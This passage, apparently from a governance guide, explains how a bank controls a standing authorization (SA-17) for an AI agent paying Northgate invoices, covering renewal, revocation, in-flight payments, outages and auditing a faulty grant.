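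SA-17 expires on 30 June unless something ends it sooner. If nobody renews it, the next payment goes to Brandt for approval. Before renewing it, Feld needs to see how many payments went out, how many a reviewer checked, what the reviewer found and which payments the gate refused. A renewal is a new decision with a new version number, and the bank keeps the old version because the payment of 4 May depended on it.

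Feld should check any change that widens the grant especially carefully. When Shivakumar and colleagues raised the limit on how often an agent could send a report, every task that had worked before still worked, but the agent could now send the report twice. Testing only whether the old payments still go through would miss this kind of problem, so the bank also has to check which payments the new version would allow that the old one refused.

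Events unrelated to the agent can also cancel a standing approval. IMDA's triggers for reviewing a system include changes in the business context and legal requirements, as well as technical changes and poor performance. For instance, if Northgate became insolvent, the bank might have to pay an administrator instead, even though the agent and the invoices had not changed.

The gate has to check for these events just before the money leaves, because an allowed payment may wait in a queue. *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization* gives an example in which new evidence lowers a trading agent's limit while an approved order is waiting. The gate rejects the order because its version number is out of date. The proposal's tests covered only a simulated trading system.

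The same paper allows an agent's authority to be reduced instead of cancelled, whether to lower limits, mandatory human approval or recommendations only, and restored when new evidence justifies it. After a model update, the bank could send every Northgate payment to Brandt, then review half of them, and return to one in five once the new model had its own record. Each step would need a new grant, because SA-17 ends with the update.

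People must also be able to withdraw the grant without waiting for a listed event. Feld, Brandt and the compliance team should each be able to suspend it immediately, but only someone with authority over the series should be able to restore it. According to *Delegation Rights* (2026), withdrawal should invalidate the agent's active credentials and stop pending automated actions. Li and colleagues point out that the Model Context Protocol has no mechanism for revoking a permission, so the bank has to build one into its gate.

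A payment may already be in progress when someone withdraws the grant. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* recommends that reviewers check whether revoking a task also stops calls in progress. Xu and colleagues use a single ledger to determine which came first, the withdrawal or the payment's reservation. If the withdrawal reaches the ledger before the gate has reserved the payment, the payment cannot begin. If the reservation came first, the money may have left, and the system keeps the same reference while it checks whether it has. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (2026) notes that blocking a retry is not enough, because the outcome of the original request remains unknown.

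### Outages and faulty grants

If the gate cannot read the grant or its running totals, it should block the payment. IMDA recommends the same default when human supervisors are unreachable, and *A Unified Policy Architecture (UPA)* (2026), a design for business software, ends or holds an action when an approval request times out. Northgate can usually wait a day for its money. If a delay could cause harm, as with an urgent delivery of medicine, the organisation needs a manual procedure and a person on call.

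If the gate samples a payment for review and no reviewer is available, the payment should wait. If the software instead drew again until it found a payment that needed no review, busy periods would have the fewest checks.

Sometimes the bank will find that the grant itself was faulty. Suppose an auditor discovers on 2 June that the software accepted delivery notes from Northgate's other customers. The bank suspends SA-17 and any other grant with the same delivery check. It then searches its records for SA-17's ID and finds eight payments, worth 3,840 euros in all. The search must include payments with unknown outcomes, and the bank should compare the results with its account statements in case the records are missing an entry.

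A person then compares each of the eight payments with the bank's own delivery records, because the fault may have affected only some of them. The bank can stop a payment that has not gone out, but it has to ask Northgate to return money already sent. If Northgate disputes the claim, the invoice and delivery data stored with each payment help settle it.

The auditor's findings go into new entries linked to the old ones. The decision event of 4 May keeps its original text, including the statement that nobody reviewed the payment at the time, and the new entry contains the name of the person who checked it in June.
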